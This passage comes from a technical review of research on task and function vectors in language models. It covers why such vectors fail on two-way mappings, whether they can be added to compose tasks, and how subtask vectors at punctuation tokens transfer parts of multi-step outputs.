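The conjecture also implies that a vector should work about as well as one example, which can be roughly checked against the results on Llama-13B. On bijection tasks, the vector scored 51% and a single real example scored 45%. On factual knowledge the two were nearly equal, at 69% and 70%. The vector did much better on grammar tasks, with 85% against 56%, and on translation, with 74% against 58%. If the vector is one example, it is a "representative" one, as in the new name, and much better than the model usually gets from a prompt, perhaps because blending cancels the quirks of individual words.

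### How much the proof explains

Taken literally, the rank-one argument rules out too much. If every word has its own direction, a rank-one matrix can't map France to Paris and Japan to Tokyo, because those two answers don't lie on one line. It can't copy the alphabet either, because copying many independent vectors takes a high-rank matrix. The exception for $y = x$ covers only a single pair, or several pairs on the same line. Yet Llama-7B with a task vector copied letters with 98% accuracy. Dong and colleagues found that task vectors injected into small linear models performed about as well as one example, but their simulation doesn't address this problem because it used only rank-one mappings.

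The argument explains the results better if it applies to kinds of words rather than individual words. In the worked example above, $(1,0)$ stood for all lowercase letters. A rank-one matrix can then express "lowercase in, uppercase out", while another part of the model supplies the particular letter from what it learned in training. This reading accounts for the successes in only one direction, the scores near 50%, and the outputs with the right letter in the wrong case. But it goes beyond what the theorems prove, because the linear model has no stored knowledge of letters.

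There is also a gap between the proof and what a language model has to do. The proof requires $W$ to return exactly $x$ or $y$, whereas the model only has to give the right token the highest score. The matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} -1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

has rank one, and it sends lowercase $(1,0)$ to $(-1,1)$ and uppercase $(0,1)$ to $(1,-1)$. In both cases the correct option scores higher, so the swap works. A blend produces this matrix if "a → A" has a weight of 1 and "B → b" a weight of −1. A plain average would never do so, but nothing in the derivation forces the weights to be positive. The failure in Llama therefore depends on which blend the model forms as well as on the rank of the result.

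And Llama is not linear. Its layers contain small networks that can combine a task with a property of the query, as the exclusive-or example showed for keeping or swapping case. A vector that simply meant "swap" could therefore work if the layers above it could apply it correctly to each query. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (Yang et al., 2026) gives some support for the linear picture, as it finds that a task vector's effect travels through a transformer in a largely linear way. The layers rotate early vectors towards directions that raise the scores of relevant labels, and mostly enlarge later ones. That would give much the same push to every query, which doesn't help when half the queries need the opposite push. But a vector's effect can travel linearly even if the whole route from query to answer is not linear, so this finding doesn't establish that the proof applies to Llama.

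A different theory predicts the same failure. Bu et al. (2025), in *Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts*, analyse transformers with nonlinear layers and show how training can lead them to recall facts by vector arithmetic. In its simplest form, this means adding a task vector to the query's vector to get the answer. Adding a fixed non-zero vector cannot both turn "a" into "A" and turn "A" back into "a", for the reason Todd and colleagues gave about antonyms. Both theories predict low bijection scores, so the scores are not specific evidence for blended examples or for linear attention.

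The way researchers extract the vector may also contribute. They take it from a prompt that ends in a dummy query, and in a bijection task that query calls for one of the two directions. If the dummy is "d", the model may already have determined that the answer should be uppercase by the layer where they copy the arrow's hidden state. The copied state may then encode "give an uppercase letter" instead of "swap the case", so it would work on lowercase queries and fail on uppercase ones. With dummy and test queries drawn at random, this would also give an accuracy of about half.

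An overall accuracy of 55% is compatible with either explanation, but an experiment could distinguish them. If the dummy query causes the errors, accuracy should be high when it has the same case as the test query and low when it doesn't. If the vector is a blend of only the examples, accuracy should depend on the balance of directions among them and not on the dummy's case.

### Why antonyms are an exception

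Dong and colleagues explain the two successes by matching them to the two cases in the proof. Copying is $y = x$, and they treat antonyms as $y = -x$. The antonym match is doubtful because "hot" and "cold" are both temperature adjectives and appear in similar sentences, so their vectors should have much in common. They could be opposites only after subtracting what they share. But any two vectors become opposites once their average is subtracted, including those for "a" and "A", so allowing that subtraction would predict that case swapping also works.

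It seems more likely that antonyms succeed because the model never has to choose a direction. "Give the opposite" is the same instruction for "hot" as for "cold", and training includes examples in both directions. If the kinds of words involved are what matter, antonyms also resemble copying, because the input and the answer are both adjectives and the vector only has to indicate which relation to use. Swapping case or switching between English and French requires the model to identify which kind of input it has been given and produce the other kind.

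*Rules Amortize, Pairings Don't* (Jhingran, 2026) gives a further reason to doubt that geometry makes antonyms easy. Jhingran tested antonyms and eight grammar tasks from the same collection on two versions of GPT-2, a model family from 2019. On GPT-2-large, ten examples gave 70% accuracy on antonyms. Jhingran also trained one fixed vector per task to maximize accuracy, and the antonym vector reached only 42%, the lowest score of the nine tasks. If antonyms were just $y = -x$, training should have found a good vector for them. Jhingran argues that antonyms follow no general rule, so a model has to know each pair, and a vector can't add pairs that the model doesn't already connect. This fits the Llama result if the larger model has learned the pairs better.

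Jhingran's study isn't a replication of the two-way test, since each vector had to handle one direction only. It does bear on how far the rank-one argument reaches. Jhingran takes it to mean that a single vector must fail on word-level mappings such as inflection and translation, even in one direction. Vectors extracted in the usual way did fail on GPT-2, with no score above 10%. But Llama-7B scored between 65% and 97% with extracted vectors on the same kinds of one-way grammar tasks. Within GPT-2-large, too, the trained vector for turning "going" into "go" reached 82%, compared with 66% for ten examples. The failures of extracted vectors on GPT-2 therefore say more about that model, or about extraction, than about any limit on what one vector can express. (Jhingran's main proposal, a vector computed anew for each query, is a different kind of remedy.)

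### Several vectors at once

If one vector is worth one example, several vectors should be worth several examples. Dong and colleagues tested this with prompts that contained between one and four real examples as well as the query. They extracted a separate vector for every arrow in the prompt, each from its own set of ten examples, and overwrote all the arrows. For comparison, they overwrote only the last arrow in the usual way. These are the average scores on the eight bijection tasks in Llama-13B:

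| Real examples in the prompt | No vector | Vector at the last arrow | Vectors at every arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.3% | 50.7% | – |
| 1 | 44.8% | 60.4% | 61.8% |
| 2 | 56.5% | 62.4% | 64.5% |
| 3 | 62.2% | 66.5% | 68.1% |
| 4 | 67.2% | 70.4% | 72.5% |

The extra vectors add between 1.3 and 2.1 points, but in Pythia-12B they add less than one point at each length. The improvement appears in all eight comparisons, so it probably isn't due to chance, but it is about as large as the variation between repeated runs. Most of the gain over the zero-shot score comes from the real examples.

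This only weakly supports the rank-one explanation. In the theory, a prompt with one real example and one injected vector already counts as two examples, and two suitable examples are enough for the linear model to do the case swap. If rank were the only obstacle, accuracy should rise sharply once both directions were present. Dong and colleagues attribute the small gain to the last arrow. Each token in a language model can attend only to earlier ones, so only the last arrow can gather information from the whole prompt, and later layers rely on it most. They point out that Hendel and colleagues could make a model switch tasks by overwriting that arrow alone, even with examples of another task still in the prompt. The linear analysis treats all the arrows as equally important.

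### Evidence from other models

Other models show the same basic failure. With a vector in a zero-shot prompt, Llama-13B averaged 51% on bijections and between 69% and 86% on the other four groups of tasks. Pythia-12B averaged 42% on bijections and between 62% and 85% on the other groups. All three models date from 2023, and nobody seems to have repeated the two-way test on a recent one. A newer model might learn "go / went" properly from ten examples, which would make it a fairer test of the vector, or it might represent "swap" as a single operation, as Llama-7B seems to represent "opposite".

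The closest evidence from a newer model concerns negation. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) compares two tasks in GPT-J and Qwen3-4B, using both function vectors and overwritten hidden states. In negation cue extraction, where the model picks out the expression that marks a negation, vectors reached about 90% accuracy in GPT-J and 80% in Qwen3-4B. In negation resolution, they reached between 0% and 50%, depending on the model and method, and overwriting tended to work better than adding. Neither task joins a mapping with its inverse, so the rank-one argument does not directly apply to either. The result does show that task vectors can work well for one task and poorly for a closely related one, even in a model released well after Llama-7B.

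## Adding task vectors to make a combined task

Evidence on whether task vectors are composable is easy to misread, because researchers use "addition" for at least three operations:

| Operation | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling examples of one task | $v \approx \sum_i w_i v_i$ | "hot → cold" and "up → down" each contribute to the antonym vector |
| Analogy | $v_{\text{last, capital}} \approx v_{\text{last, copy}} + v_{\text{first, capital}} - v_{\text{first, copy}}$ | Three list tasks give the vector for a fourth |
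| Chaining | $v_{g \circ f} \approx v_f + v_g$ | Find the opposite of a word, then translate it into French |

Here $w_i$ is the weight on the $i$-th example, and $g \circ f$ applies $f$ and then $g$, giving $g(f(x))$. A model's vectors may support one of these operations but not the others.

### Pooling examples of one task

In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much each example contributes to a function vector. They extracted a vector from a single prompt instead of averaging over many. They then reran the prompt once for each example, letting the last token attend only to the query and that example, which gave a separate vector $v_i$ per example.

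If the contributions add up, a weighted sum of the $v_i$ should reproduce the vector from the full prompt. Wang and colleagues fitted one weight for each position in the prompt and used the same weights across a batch of prompts. In Gemma-2-2B, the average cosine similarity between the sum and the full vector was at least 0.925, where 1 means the same direction. Injecting the sum into zero-shot prompts recovered most of the full vector's accuracy.

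The model computes attention weights afresh for every prompt, so one fixed set of weights need not fit them all, even though an attention head's output is always a weighted sum. However, when Wang and colleagues swapped the example vectors between prompts for the same task as a control, the cosine similarity often still reached 0.80 to 0.85. Much of the fit therefore comes from what all examples of a task have in common.

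The weights also depend on what the other examples show. In one task, the model had to turn verbs into the past tense. Some examples, such as "let → let", were ambiguous because they could equally have meant "copy the word", while others, such as "make → made", were clear. When the second and fourth of five examples were the clear ones, their weights were 0.39 and 0.50, and the other three had weights of 0.21, 0.07 and −0.01. When the experimenters stopped the examples from attending to one another, the last example had the largest weight, even though it was ambiguous.

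These results are good evidence for pooling and broadly fit Dong and colleagues' conjecture that a task vector is a blend of examples. But every $v_i$ in the sum comes from an example of the same task, so the results leave open whether adding the vectors of two different tasks would produce a combined task. Wang and colleagues name compositional reasoning as a challenge for future work.

### Analogies between tasks

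Todd and colleagues tested analogies on lists such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". For this list, "first copy" gives Italy, "last copy" gives France and "first capital" gives Rome. They extracted a function vector for each of these tasks and combined them:

$$v^*_{\text{last, capital}} = v_{\text{last, copy}} + v_{\text{first, capital}} - v_{\text{first, copy}}$$

If this works, the new vector should make the model answer "Paris", although no example of "last capital" went into it.

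To see why they subtract a vector, suppose that each one is the sum of a constant $m$, a part $p$ for the position and a part $q$ for what to do with the word. Then

$$(m + p_{\text{last}} + q_{\text{copy}}) + (m + p_{\text{first}} + q_{\text{capital}}) - (m + p_{\text{first}} + q_{\text{copy}}) = m + p_{\text{last}} + q_{\text{capital}}.$$

Without the subtraction, the result would contain the constant twice, plus instructions for both positions and both transformations (copying and naming a capital). The analogy is exact when the four-cell difference introduced earlier is zero, with position and transformation as the two factors instead of task and query.

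The results for GPT-J date from 2023. Unlike the early scores for function vectors, they count every query.

| Task on the last item of a list | Ten examples | Vector extracted from the combined task | Vector built by analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 25% | 2% | 7% |
| Capitalize | 91% | 64% | 76% |
| Capitalize first letter | 75% | 76% | 95% |
| Country to capital | 32% | 15% | 60% |
| English to French | 45% | 16% | 6% |
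| Present to past | 89% | 18% | 29% |
| Product to company | 35% | 30% | 41% |
| Singular to plural | 90% | 28% | 29% |

On three tasks, the vector built by analogy beat ten real examples. The largest gain was on country to capital, where the vector scored 60% and the examples 32%. GPT-J had evidently stored more of the capitals than it produced from the examples, so it probably had trouble inferring the combined rule, which the analogy supplied.

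The failures are just as large. On English to French, accuracy fell from 45% with examples to 6% with the analogy, and on present to past it fell from 89% to 29%. These two failures probably have different causes. For the past tense, the vector extracted directly from the combined task did even worse than the analogy, at 18%. Even on single words, the past-tense vector reached only about 20% in one of Todd and colleagues' zero-shot tests. Because that vector was weak to begin with, the low score is little evidence about addition. The French vector reached 45% on single words, so more was lost in combining it with "last".

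Over the eight tasks, the vector built by analogy averaged 43%, compared with 31% for the directly extracted vector and 60% for ten examples. The vector built from parts usually did at least as well as the one extracted whole, but both often did far worse than the examples.

Todd and colleagues suggest that these analogies may work because selecting a word and transforming it are separate operations. One mechanism could find the last word in the list while another mapped it to a capital city, so a vector could trigger both without interference. This explanation fits the successes, but not why French translation fails where naming a capital succeeds, since both transform an already selected word.

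Analogies of this kind extend to weights. *Linking Rapid Learning to Compositional Structure in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that recombining vectors of a network's adapted weights can produce new functions.

### Why a plain sum cannot express order

"Last capital" chains two functions, but their order doesn't matter. Taking the last country and naming its capital gives the same answer as naming every country's capital and taking the last one.

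For many pairs of functions, order matters. Let $f$ reverse a word and $g$ remove its first letter. If $x$ is "stop", reversing it first gives "pots", so $g(f(x))$ is "ots". Removing the first letter first gives "top", so $f(g(x))$ is "pot".

A sum has no order:

$$v_f + v_g = v_g + v_f.$$

If an experimenter adds this sum to the hidden state at some layer, the model ends up in the same state whichever order the experimenter intended. Assuming the model always outputs its most probable answer, it gives the same answer for both orders. On queries where the two orders have different correct answers, that answer can be right for at most one order, so accuracy averaged over both orders cannot exceed 50%.

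The argument does not depend on how the model works internally, but it doesn't show that the sum must fail for one particular order, since the later layers might happen to reverse words before removing letters. It also doesn't apply to functions that give the same result in either order.

To handle both orders, the model would need some information besides the sum. One possibility is to mark each vector with its place in the chain, for example by multiplying it by a matrix:

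$$v_{g \circ f} = A v_f + B v_g.$$

Here $A$ marks the first step and $B$ the second. Exchanging the functions gives $A v_g + B v_f$, which is generally a different vector. Unequal weights, as in $2v_f + v_g$, would also break the symmetry. In both cases, the later layers would have to respond correctly to how the order is marked, and ordinary training isn't guaranteed to teach them to.

An experimenter could also inject $v_f$ at a lower layer and $v_g$ at a higher one, so that the model receives the second instruction after carrying out the first. Another option is an analogy built from vectors for two-step tasks. A vector for "reverse, then capitalize" could already encode that reversing comes first, and the analogy would preserve that order.

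Even if the model knows the order, it must still compute $f(x)$ and then apply $g$ to the result. Models can fail at this even when no task vector is used. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, confirm this for two-step factual recall, where a model may complete each step separately but fail to complete the whole chain.

### Plain sums of antonym and translation vectors

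Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Task-driven Layerwise Additive Activation Intervention*, tested the plain sum of two task vectors on chained tasks. They trained each task's vector on ten input-output pairs instead of extracting it from prompts. The training made the right answer more likely when the vector was added at layer 4 of Llama-3-8B. They then added the vector for antonyms or synonyms to the vector for translation, and compared the sum with a new vector trained on ten examples of the combined task.

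| Combined task | Exact matches, sum | Exact matches, new vector | Accepted by GPT-4, sum | Accepted by GPT-4, new vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym in French | 32% | 55% | 73% | 90% |
| Antonym in German | 24% | 55% | 31% | 72% |
| Synonym in French | 64% | 77% | 85% | 94% |
| Synonym in German | 60% | 78% | 90% | 98% |

The synonym results are hard to interpret. The synonym vector alone gave only 35% exact matches, so 64% on a harder task is surprising. Synonyms often share a translation, so a model that ignored the synonym instruction and translated the original word into French could often give the expected answer.

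Antonyms are a better test, because just translating the original word gives the wrong answer. On its own, the antonym vector scored 51% and the French vector 80%. Their sum scored 32%, while a perfect combination would score about 41% if the two steps failed independently. For German, the sum scored 24%, and the same calculation gives 32%. Adding the vectors therefore loses less accuracy than the low scores suggest, although the results varied a good deal between runs and independence is a rough assumption.

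A plain sum succeeds in these cases, but this doesn't conflict with the argument about order, because "hot" leads to "froid" whether the model finds the opposite before or after translating.

### Pairs of visual attributes

In *On the Additive Compositionality of Task Vectors in Vision-Language Models*, Shi, Wei and Inoue (2026) tested plain sums of task vectors in models that take both images and text. Each basic task concerns one attribute of an object (its shape, colour, material, size or position), and each combined task concerns two. One example prompt pairs an image with the words "red cube" and the answer "no".

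They extracted a hidden state for each basic task from prompts with three examples and a dummy query. They then added two of these vectors to the hidden state of a prompt with no examples. For comparison, they injected a vector extracted from examples of the combined task. The images came from CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes with simple objects, and GQA, a set of questions about photographs. Averaged over the pairs of attributes, accuracy was as follows:

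| Images | Model | Three examples | Vector from the combined task | Sum of two vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | IDEFICS-8B | 74% | 69% | 67% |
| CLEVR | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 69% | 42% | 20% |
| CLEVR | Qwen2-VL-7B | 56% | 64% | 21% |
| GQA | IDEFICS-8B | 71% | 62% | 65% |
| GQA | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 68% | 61% | 65% |
| GQA | Qwen2-VL-7B | 66% | 63% | 60% |

In IDEFICS, the sum did about as well as the vector from the combined task on both CLEVR and GQA. Sums of randomly chosen attribute vectors reached only 39% on CLEVR and 26% on GQA, so the gain depends on adding the right vectors. Some sums of three attribute vectors also worked. For colour, size and material, the sum reached 96%, compared with 86% for the vector from the combined task. But for shape, colour and position, it reached 52%, compared with 77%.

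Shi and colleagues conclude that task vectors in vision-language models are additively compositional, but the results for the other two models, Qwen and LLaVA, don't support such a general claim. On CLEVR, Qwen's sums scored between 18% and 25% on all five pairs tested, while the vectors from the combined tasks scored between 35% and 90%. LLaVA's results are harder to interpret because its vectors from the combined tasks also failed on three pairs. On the two pairs where those vectors worked well, they scored 81% and 95%, while the sums scored 22% and 27%.

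Shi and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between the sum and the vector from the combined task. In Qwen, it was between 0.85 and 0.90 across the layers they examined, higher than in IDEFICS, where the sums worked. Even random sums had a similarity of 0.76 to 0.80 in Qwen. Similar directions are therefore poor evidence that two vectors have the same effect. Hidden states from the same kind of prompt share a large common part, which a plain sum counts twice and an analogy would remove.

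The IDEFICS result supports adding tasks that apply independently to the same object. It is not evidence for chaining, because the model doesn't have to use the object's colour to answer the question about its shape. A sum also doesn't preserve the order of the tasks, but that causes no difficulty here because "red and a cube" means the same as "a cube and red".

### When the model fails even with examples

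A summed vector can also score low because the model hasn't learned the combined task from examples, as with some of the two-way verb tasks in Llama-7B. In *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied this problem without injecting any vectors. They tested 12 open models with up to 70 billion parameters on nine combined tasks. In one task, an asterisk means "give the opposite of each word" and a hash sign means "swap the words", so the correct answer to "* Rich Humble #" is "Proud Poor".

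The prompts contained examples of each simple task and of the combined task. More examples of the combined task improved accuracy, but more examples of the simple tasks generally reduced it. In Llama-13B, average accuracy fell by 7.5% when the number of examples per simple task rose from 2 to 30. The models often carried out only one of the two tasks, and adding examples of the opposites task made them more likely to give opposites without swapping the words.

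Liu and colleagues then labelled the examples by step, writing each simple example as part of a longer chain with question marks in place of the missing steps. In 11 of the 12 models, accuracy was higher with these labelled examples than with unlabelled worked examples that showed the intermediate result. Llama-65B, for instance, improved from 64% to 76%. Information about where each skill belongs in the chain helps even when the model has all the examples in its prompt, and a plain sum of task vectors lacks that information.

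The scores with examples also help explain the failures Todd and colleagues found. With ten examples, GPT-J scored only 25% on antonyms of the last item, so a low score from the analogy is unsurprising. But it scored 89% on the past tense with examples, so that failure must come from the vectors or how they were used.

Liu and colleagues' results also suggest why a plain sum might fail even when order doesn't matter. Suppose that pooling extends to a prompt that mixes antonym examples with French examples, which Wang and colleagues did not test. The function vector would then be close to a weighted sum of an antonym vector and a French vector. Such a prompt pairs some words with their opposites and others with their French translations, so either would be a reasonable answer to the query, but none of its examples gives a French antonym. If the later layers respond to the sum as they would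 to that prompt, the model will do one task or the other instead of both.

Nguyen and colleagues obtained French antonyms, so this does not always happen, at least with trained vectors. Accuracy on the combined task doesn't measure how often it happens. To find that out, an experimenter would also have to count the answers that are correct for only one of the two tasks, as Liu and colleagues did for prompts.

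## Tasks with several parts

Many everyday tasks need an answer with several parts, each with its own rule, whereas chaining two functions produces only one answer. An example is giving every word in a sentence a grammatical label. The experimenter usually injects the task vector once, before the answer begins, and the model then has to write a dozen tokens or more under its influence.

### Three thousand everyday tasks

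Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2025), in *One Task Vector is not Enough*, tested task vectors on a much wider range of tasks than earlier studies. From Alpaca, a public collection of instructions with model-written answers, they chose 3,096 instructions that allowed many different inputs and had checkable answers. Two large Qwen models then wrote at least 30 input-output pairs for each instruction. The researchers extracted vectors from prompts with seven examples and injected them into Llama-3-8B by overwriting its activations at layer 15, the layer that had worked best on a sample of 1,000 tasks.

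Most of these tasks have no single correct answer, so a language model scored each output's format and correctness separately from 0 to 10. Even at the best layer, correctness scores averaged below 3. Format scores were consistently higher. The vector often produced the right kind of answer, such as a category label, but not the correct one.

Here are some of the tasks on which the vector did well or badly:

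| Instruction | Input | Output with the vector | Output with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate into French | A sentence about a dystopian novel | A good translation, with "livre" (book) for "novel" | The same, with "roman" |
| Classify as technology, business, travel or sports | World Cup football results | Sports | Sports |
| Rewrite as a command | It's crucial to save water. | Save water. | Save water. |
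| Categorize the items by type | Banana, Pen, Shark | The three words, in several orders | Each item with its type |
| Label the parts of speech | We love to travel in the summer. | The sentence, unchanged | Each word with a label, one of them wrong |

The French sentence is as long as some of the failed answers, so length alone doesn't explain the difference. Translation applies one instruction throughout, and the French words already written help the model continue in French. Labelling a sentence requires the model to alternate between copying a word and naming its type. In both failures the model copied and never labelled, but it did much the same without a vector.

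The examples suggest that tasks with several parts are harder to transfer, but the scores for the whole collection can't confirm this because Tikhonov and colleagues grouped the tasks by the first word of the instruction ("classify", "rewrite", "describe"), not by the number of parts. They ran a separate experiment to find out why a single vector might fail.

### From a car description to three fields

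In this experiment, the model reads a description of a car for sale and has to produce a short record in JSON, a text format that pairs names with values:

`{"color":"red","city":"Sydney","model":"Cullinan"}`

The prompt contains seven examples, each with the same three fields in the same order. Llama-3-8B's tokenizer splits the record into short tokens: an opening bracket with a quotation mark, the word "color", a colon between quotation marks, the colour itself, a comma between quotation marks, and so on. The usual task vector comes from the arrow before the opening bracket.

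Tikhonov and colleagues gave the model a new description without examples. At every token of its output, they replaced the layer-15 hidden state with each hidden state from the last example's output in turn, and noted whether the next token was correct. In their illustrated case, the example described a green car in Berlin and the new description was of a grey car in Vancouver. When they inserted the state from the colon after "color", the model wrote "gray", so the state had led the model to find the colour in the new description rather than carrying over the word "green".

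The colons after "city" and "model" are the same token as the colon after "color", but their states did not produce the colour. The arrow's state did not even make the model open the bracket. The first state that helped came from the bracket, directly before the first field name.

These are subtask vectors, hidden states taken inside the output that induce only the next part of the task. To measure their effect, Tikhonov and colleagues took 100 pairs of prompts and recorded the average probability that the model gave to the correct next token at six points in the record:

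| Correct next token | No vector | Usual vector, at the arrow | Subtask vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| "color" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| The car's colour | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.61 |
| "city" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| The car's city | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| "model" | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| The car's model | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

The usual vector changed no probability by more than 0.01. With no vector, the probabilities of 0.54 and 0.39 were well above the zeros for the field names, apparently because the model's input included the correct record up to that point. When the model predicted the city, it could infer how to fill that field from the completed colour field.

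### Position in a template, and the number of injections

The large gains for the field names are weak evidence of a subtask. The word after the opening bracket is "color" in every example, so by layer 15 the bracket's state may already contain a prediction of that word. Inserting the state would then only transfer that prediction.

The values are a better test because they change from car to car. But the colour always comes first and the city second, so a state that encoded "fill in the first value" would work as well as one that encoded "find the colour". The field name is also already visible in the output, and it indicates which value to find once something prompts the model to look. To separate the two meanings, an experimenter could put the city first in the examples, take a state from the colon after "city", and insert it where the new record's first value, the colour, is due. If the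 model output the city, the state would have to encode more than a position.

In *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) argue that the model encodes a template for the output rather than an abstract task. They worked mainly with Llama-3.2-3B and eight tasks. They gave the model five examples of one task and overwrote the hidden states at the examples' answers with average states from another task. For one pair of tasks, replacing the states at every answer token made the model capitalise a word instead of repeating it in 94% of cases. Across all 56 pairs, the model switched tasks in only 16.7% of cases on average, and the high scores came from pairs whose outputs had a similar shape.

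This small preprint gives some support to the template account, but one of its main tests is inconclusive. Cheng and Zhang moved states from a task with the answer "WORD" to one with the answer "WORD." and counted no transfers. If an abstract instruction to capitalise had transferred while the rest of the prompt supplied the full stop, the model would have written "WORD.", which their scoring also counts as no transfer. They also report that replacing the state at a single token never worked, but they tried the last token of the examples and the first token of the query, not the token just before the answer, where Hendel and colleagues had found their vectors.

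Another weakness of the JSON comparison is that it inserts the usual vector only once, about a dozen tokens before the last scored token, but inserts a subtask vector directly before each scored token. Some of the subtask vectors' advantage might come from this timing rather than their content. A fairer comparison would insert the usual vector at the same punctuation, as *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (Li, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) later did on a different set of tasks.

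### Decodable at almost every token

Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied when a usable task representation forms as a model reads a prompt. They tested Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters and Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion. Their prompts put "Q:" before each query and "A:" before each answer, so the colon after "A" takes the place of the arrow. They used a dummy query and overwriting, as Hendel and colleagues did, and chose the best layer for each task.

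The state at this last colon generally became a better task vector as the number of examples in the prompt rose from one to 32, and on most tasks it improved as much as the model itself did. Vectors from different prompts for the same task also became more similar. The state at the last colon therefore combines information from many examples, as the pooling experiments of Wang and colleagues would suggest.

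They then repeated the extraction at the other tokens that every prompt shares: "Q", the colon after it, the line break and "A". They moved each state to the same token in a zero-shot prompt and searched again for the best layer. On most tasks, accuracy was close to zero. Exceptions included choosing the first word of a list and matching products to companies. States from "Q" also had some success in Qwen3, probably because the answer to some tasks begins with the first word of the query.

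Yet a linear classifier could identify the task almost perfectly from any of these tokens, at least in the middle and later layers. A prompt full of country names is likely to be about capitals, so Li and colleagues tested whether the classifier was just recognising vocabulary. They trained another one on nine list tasks that used the same words, such as choosing the first word, choosing the last or reversing the list, and its accuracy was still high. The task could therefore be decoded from most of these tokens even though it could not be transferred from them.

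The division is not clean, because a state that fails at its own token may work at another. Li and colleagues took the state from the colon after "Q", inserted it at the colon after "A", and recovered part of the task accuracy, so the earlier colon must already hold some usable information about the task. In Qwen3, a good task vector from the last colon also had some effect when they inserted it at other tokens. Some failures at other tokens therefore depend on the insertion point as well as on what the state contains.

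They also tested whether the classifier used the same information that makes a vector work. In Gemma 3 27B, they trained classifiers only on the other tokens and tested them on the last colon. The classifiers identified the right task every time, except on the list operations, where they were right 75% to 81% of the time. Guessing would be right a few per cent of the time. The signal that identifies the task is therefore also present at the last colon.

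Li and colleagues then found the 20 directions in which the task vectors at the last colon varied most, and measured how much of the classifier's direction lay within them. The share was 40% to 60% for the simpler tasks and 10% to 25% for the list operations. They conclude that the two kinds of task information partly overlap. The measurement is limited because the directions in which vectors vary most may not be the ones that later layers use.

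### One vector for several answers

Most earlier studies scored only the first token of an answer, so they couldn't show how long a vector's influence lasts. Li and colleagues tested this on 16 tasks with longer answers. Ten apply one kind of operation throughout, such as giving the antonyms of three words or reversing a list of five. The other six are mixed tasks, with a different operation for each word. In one, the model must translate the first word into French and give the antonym of the second, so "liberal, continue" becomes "libéral, stop".

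They scored each item in the answer separately. To follow the vector's effect from item to item, they used only queries that the model had answered completely correctly when given eight examples. This leaves out answers the model couldn't give even with examples.

Accuracy tended to fall from one item to the next, by an amount that depended on the task. On some of the tasks that repeated one operation or rearranged a whole list, the vector kept the model doing the task through the last item. In every model, the vector supported only the first operation of the mixed tasks. For example, the model would translate "liberal" and then fail to give the opposite of "continue".

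A plausible reason is that the model never needs to hold both instructions at the colon. In an ordinary run, the examples are still in the prompt when the model reaches the comma after "libéral", so it can attend to them and retrieve the second instruction then. The zero-shot prompt has no examples to retrieve it from. The single vector fails in this case even though the model can do the whole task well when the examples are present.

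The activation at the colon may still contain some information about the later operations. Vectors for antonyms alone and vectors for antonyms as the first part of a mixed task formed separate, neighbouring clusters, even though both make the model give an antonym. The separation could also come from the different words in the two kinds of prompt, as Li and colleagues acknowledge.

### Injecting at the commas

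If the comma collects the second instruction, its hidden state should transfer that instruction. Li and colleagues inserted two different states at the commas of mixed tasks in zero-shot prompts. One was the usual task vector from the last colon. The other came from the matching comma, meaning the comma before the same operation in a prompt with eight examples. These are the average scores:

| Model | Next answer, state from the colon | Next answer, state from the matching comma | Later answers, state from the matching comma |
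|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.4% | 45.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.4% | 29.5% | 0.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.3% | 41.3% | 0.7% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.3% | 19.8% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.1% | 29.3% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.4% | 24.8% | 1.6% |

The comma's state contains information that the colon's state lacks, or at least holds it in a form that the later layers can use at a comma. The difference between the first two columns can't come from better timing or extra injections, because both states are injected at the same place.

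The result also makes it hard to explain performance on these tasks by position alone. The model can read the word "color" in the JSON record, but in a zero-shot prompt for a mixed task, only the injected state indicates that "continue" should become its opposite and not its French translation. A state that encoded only "second item" could not produce these scores. One could still describe the comma's state as part of a template whose second slot specifies "opposite", but such a template is hardly different from a subtask vector.

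But the comma's state restores only part of the ability. Its scores are lower than those of ordinary task vectors on single tasks, and its effect ends with the next answer. Li and colleagues suggest that the full instruction is spread over the colon and the comma, so either one alone is incomplete. Inserting both states, each at its own token, would test this directly. Overwriting may also cause some of the loss, since it erases information about the new query stored at the comma, such as which word comes next.

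### Counting the colours in a list

A single vector may not work even when the answer is short. In two of the tasks that Li and colleagues tested, the model counts the colours or the fruits in a list of three words. For "snake, gold, indigo", the answer to the colour task is "two". Gemma 3 improved at both tasks as the number of examples grew, but even with 32 examples the vectors recovered less than half of the accuracy that the examples gave. An earlier version of the paper grouped choosing the middle word of five with these counting tasks.

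Some closely related tasks were not in it. One asks for the position of the colour in a list ("monkey, oryx, white" gives "third") and another for the number of letters in a word. Recognising a colour or answering with a number is therefore not the obstacle. To count the colours, the model has to check each of the three words and keep a total, whereas for the position it only has to find one word. (A model that writes out its reasoning can put the running total into the text.)

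Li and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may never compress the counting procedure into the state at the last colon, or the state may contain what is needed but injecting it doesn't restart the procedure. They also suggest that overwriting may destroy partial results from the lower layers.

Function vectors add to a state without erasing it, so they partly test whether overwriting causes these failures. In Qwen3, the difficult tasks stayed difficult with function vectors, and in mixed tasks the vectors were still restricted to the first operation. This counts against overwriting as the main cause. However, Li and colleagues couldn't get function vectors to work at all in Gemma 3, so the test covers only one of the two model families.

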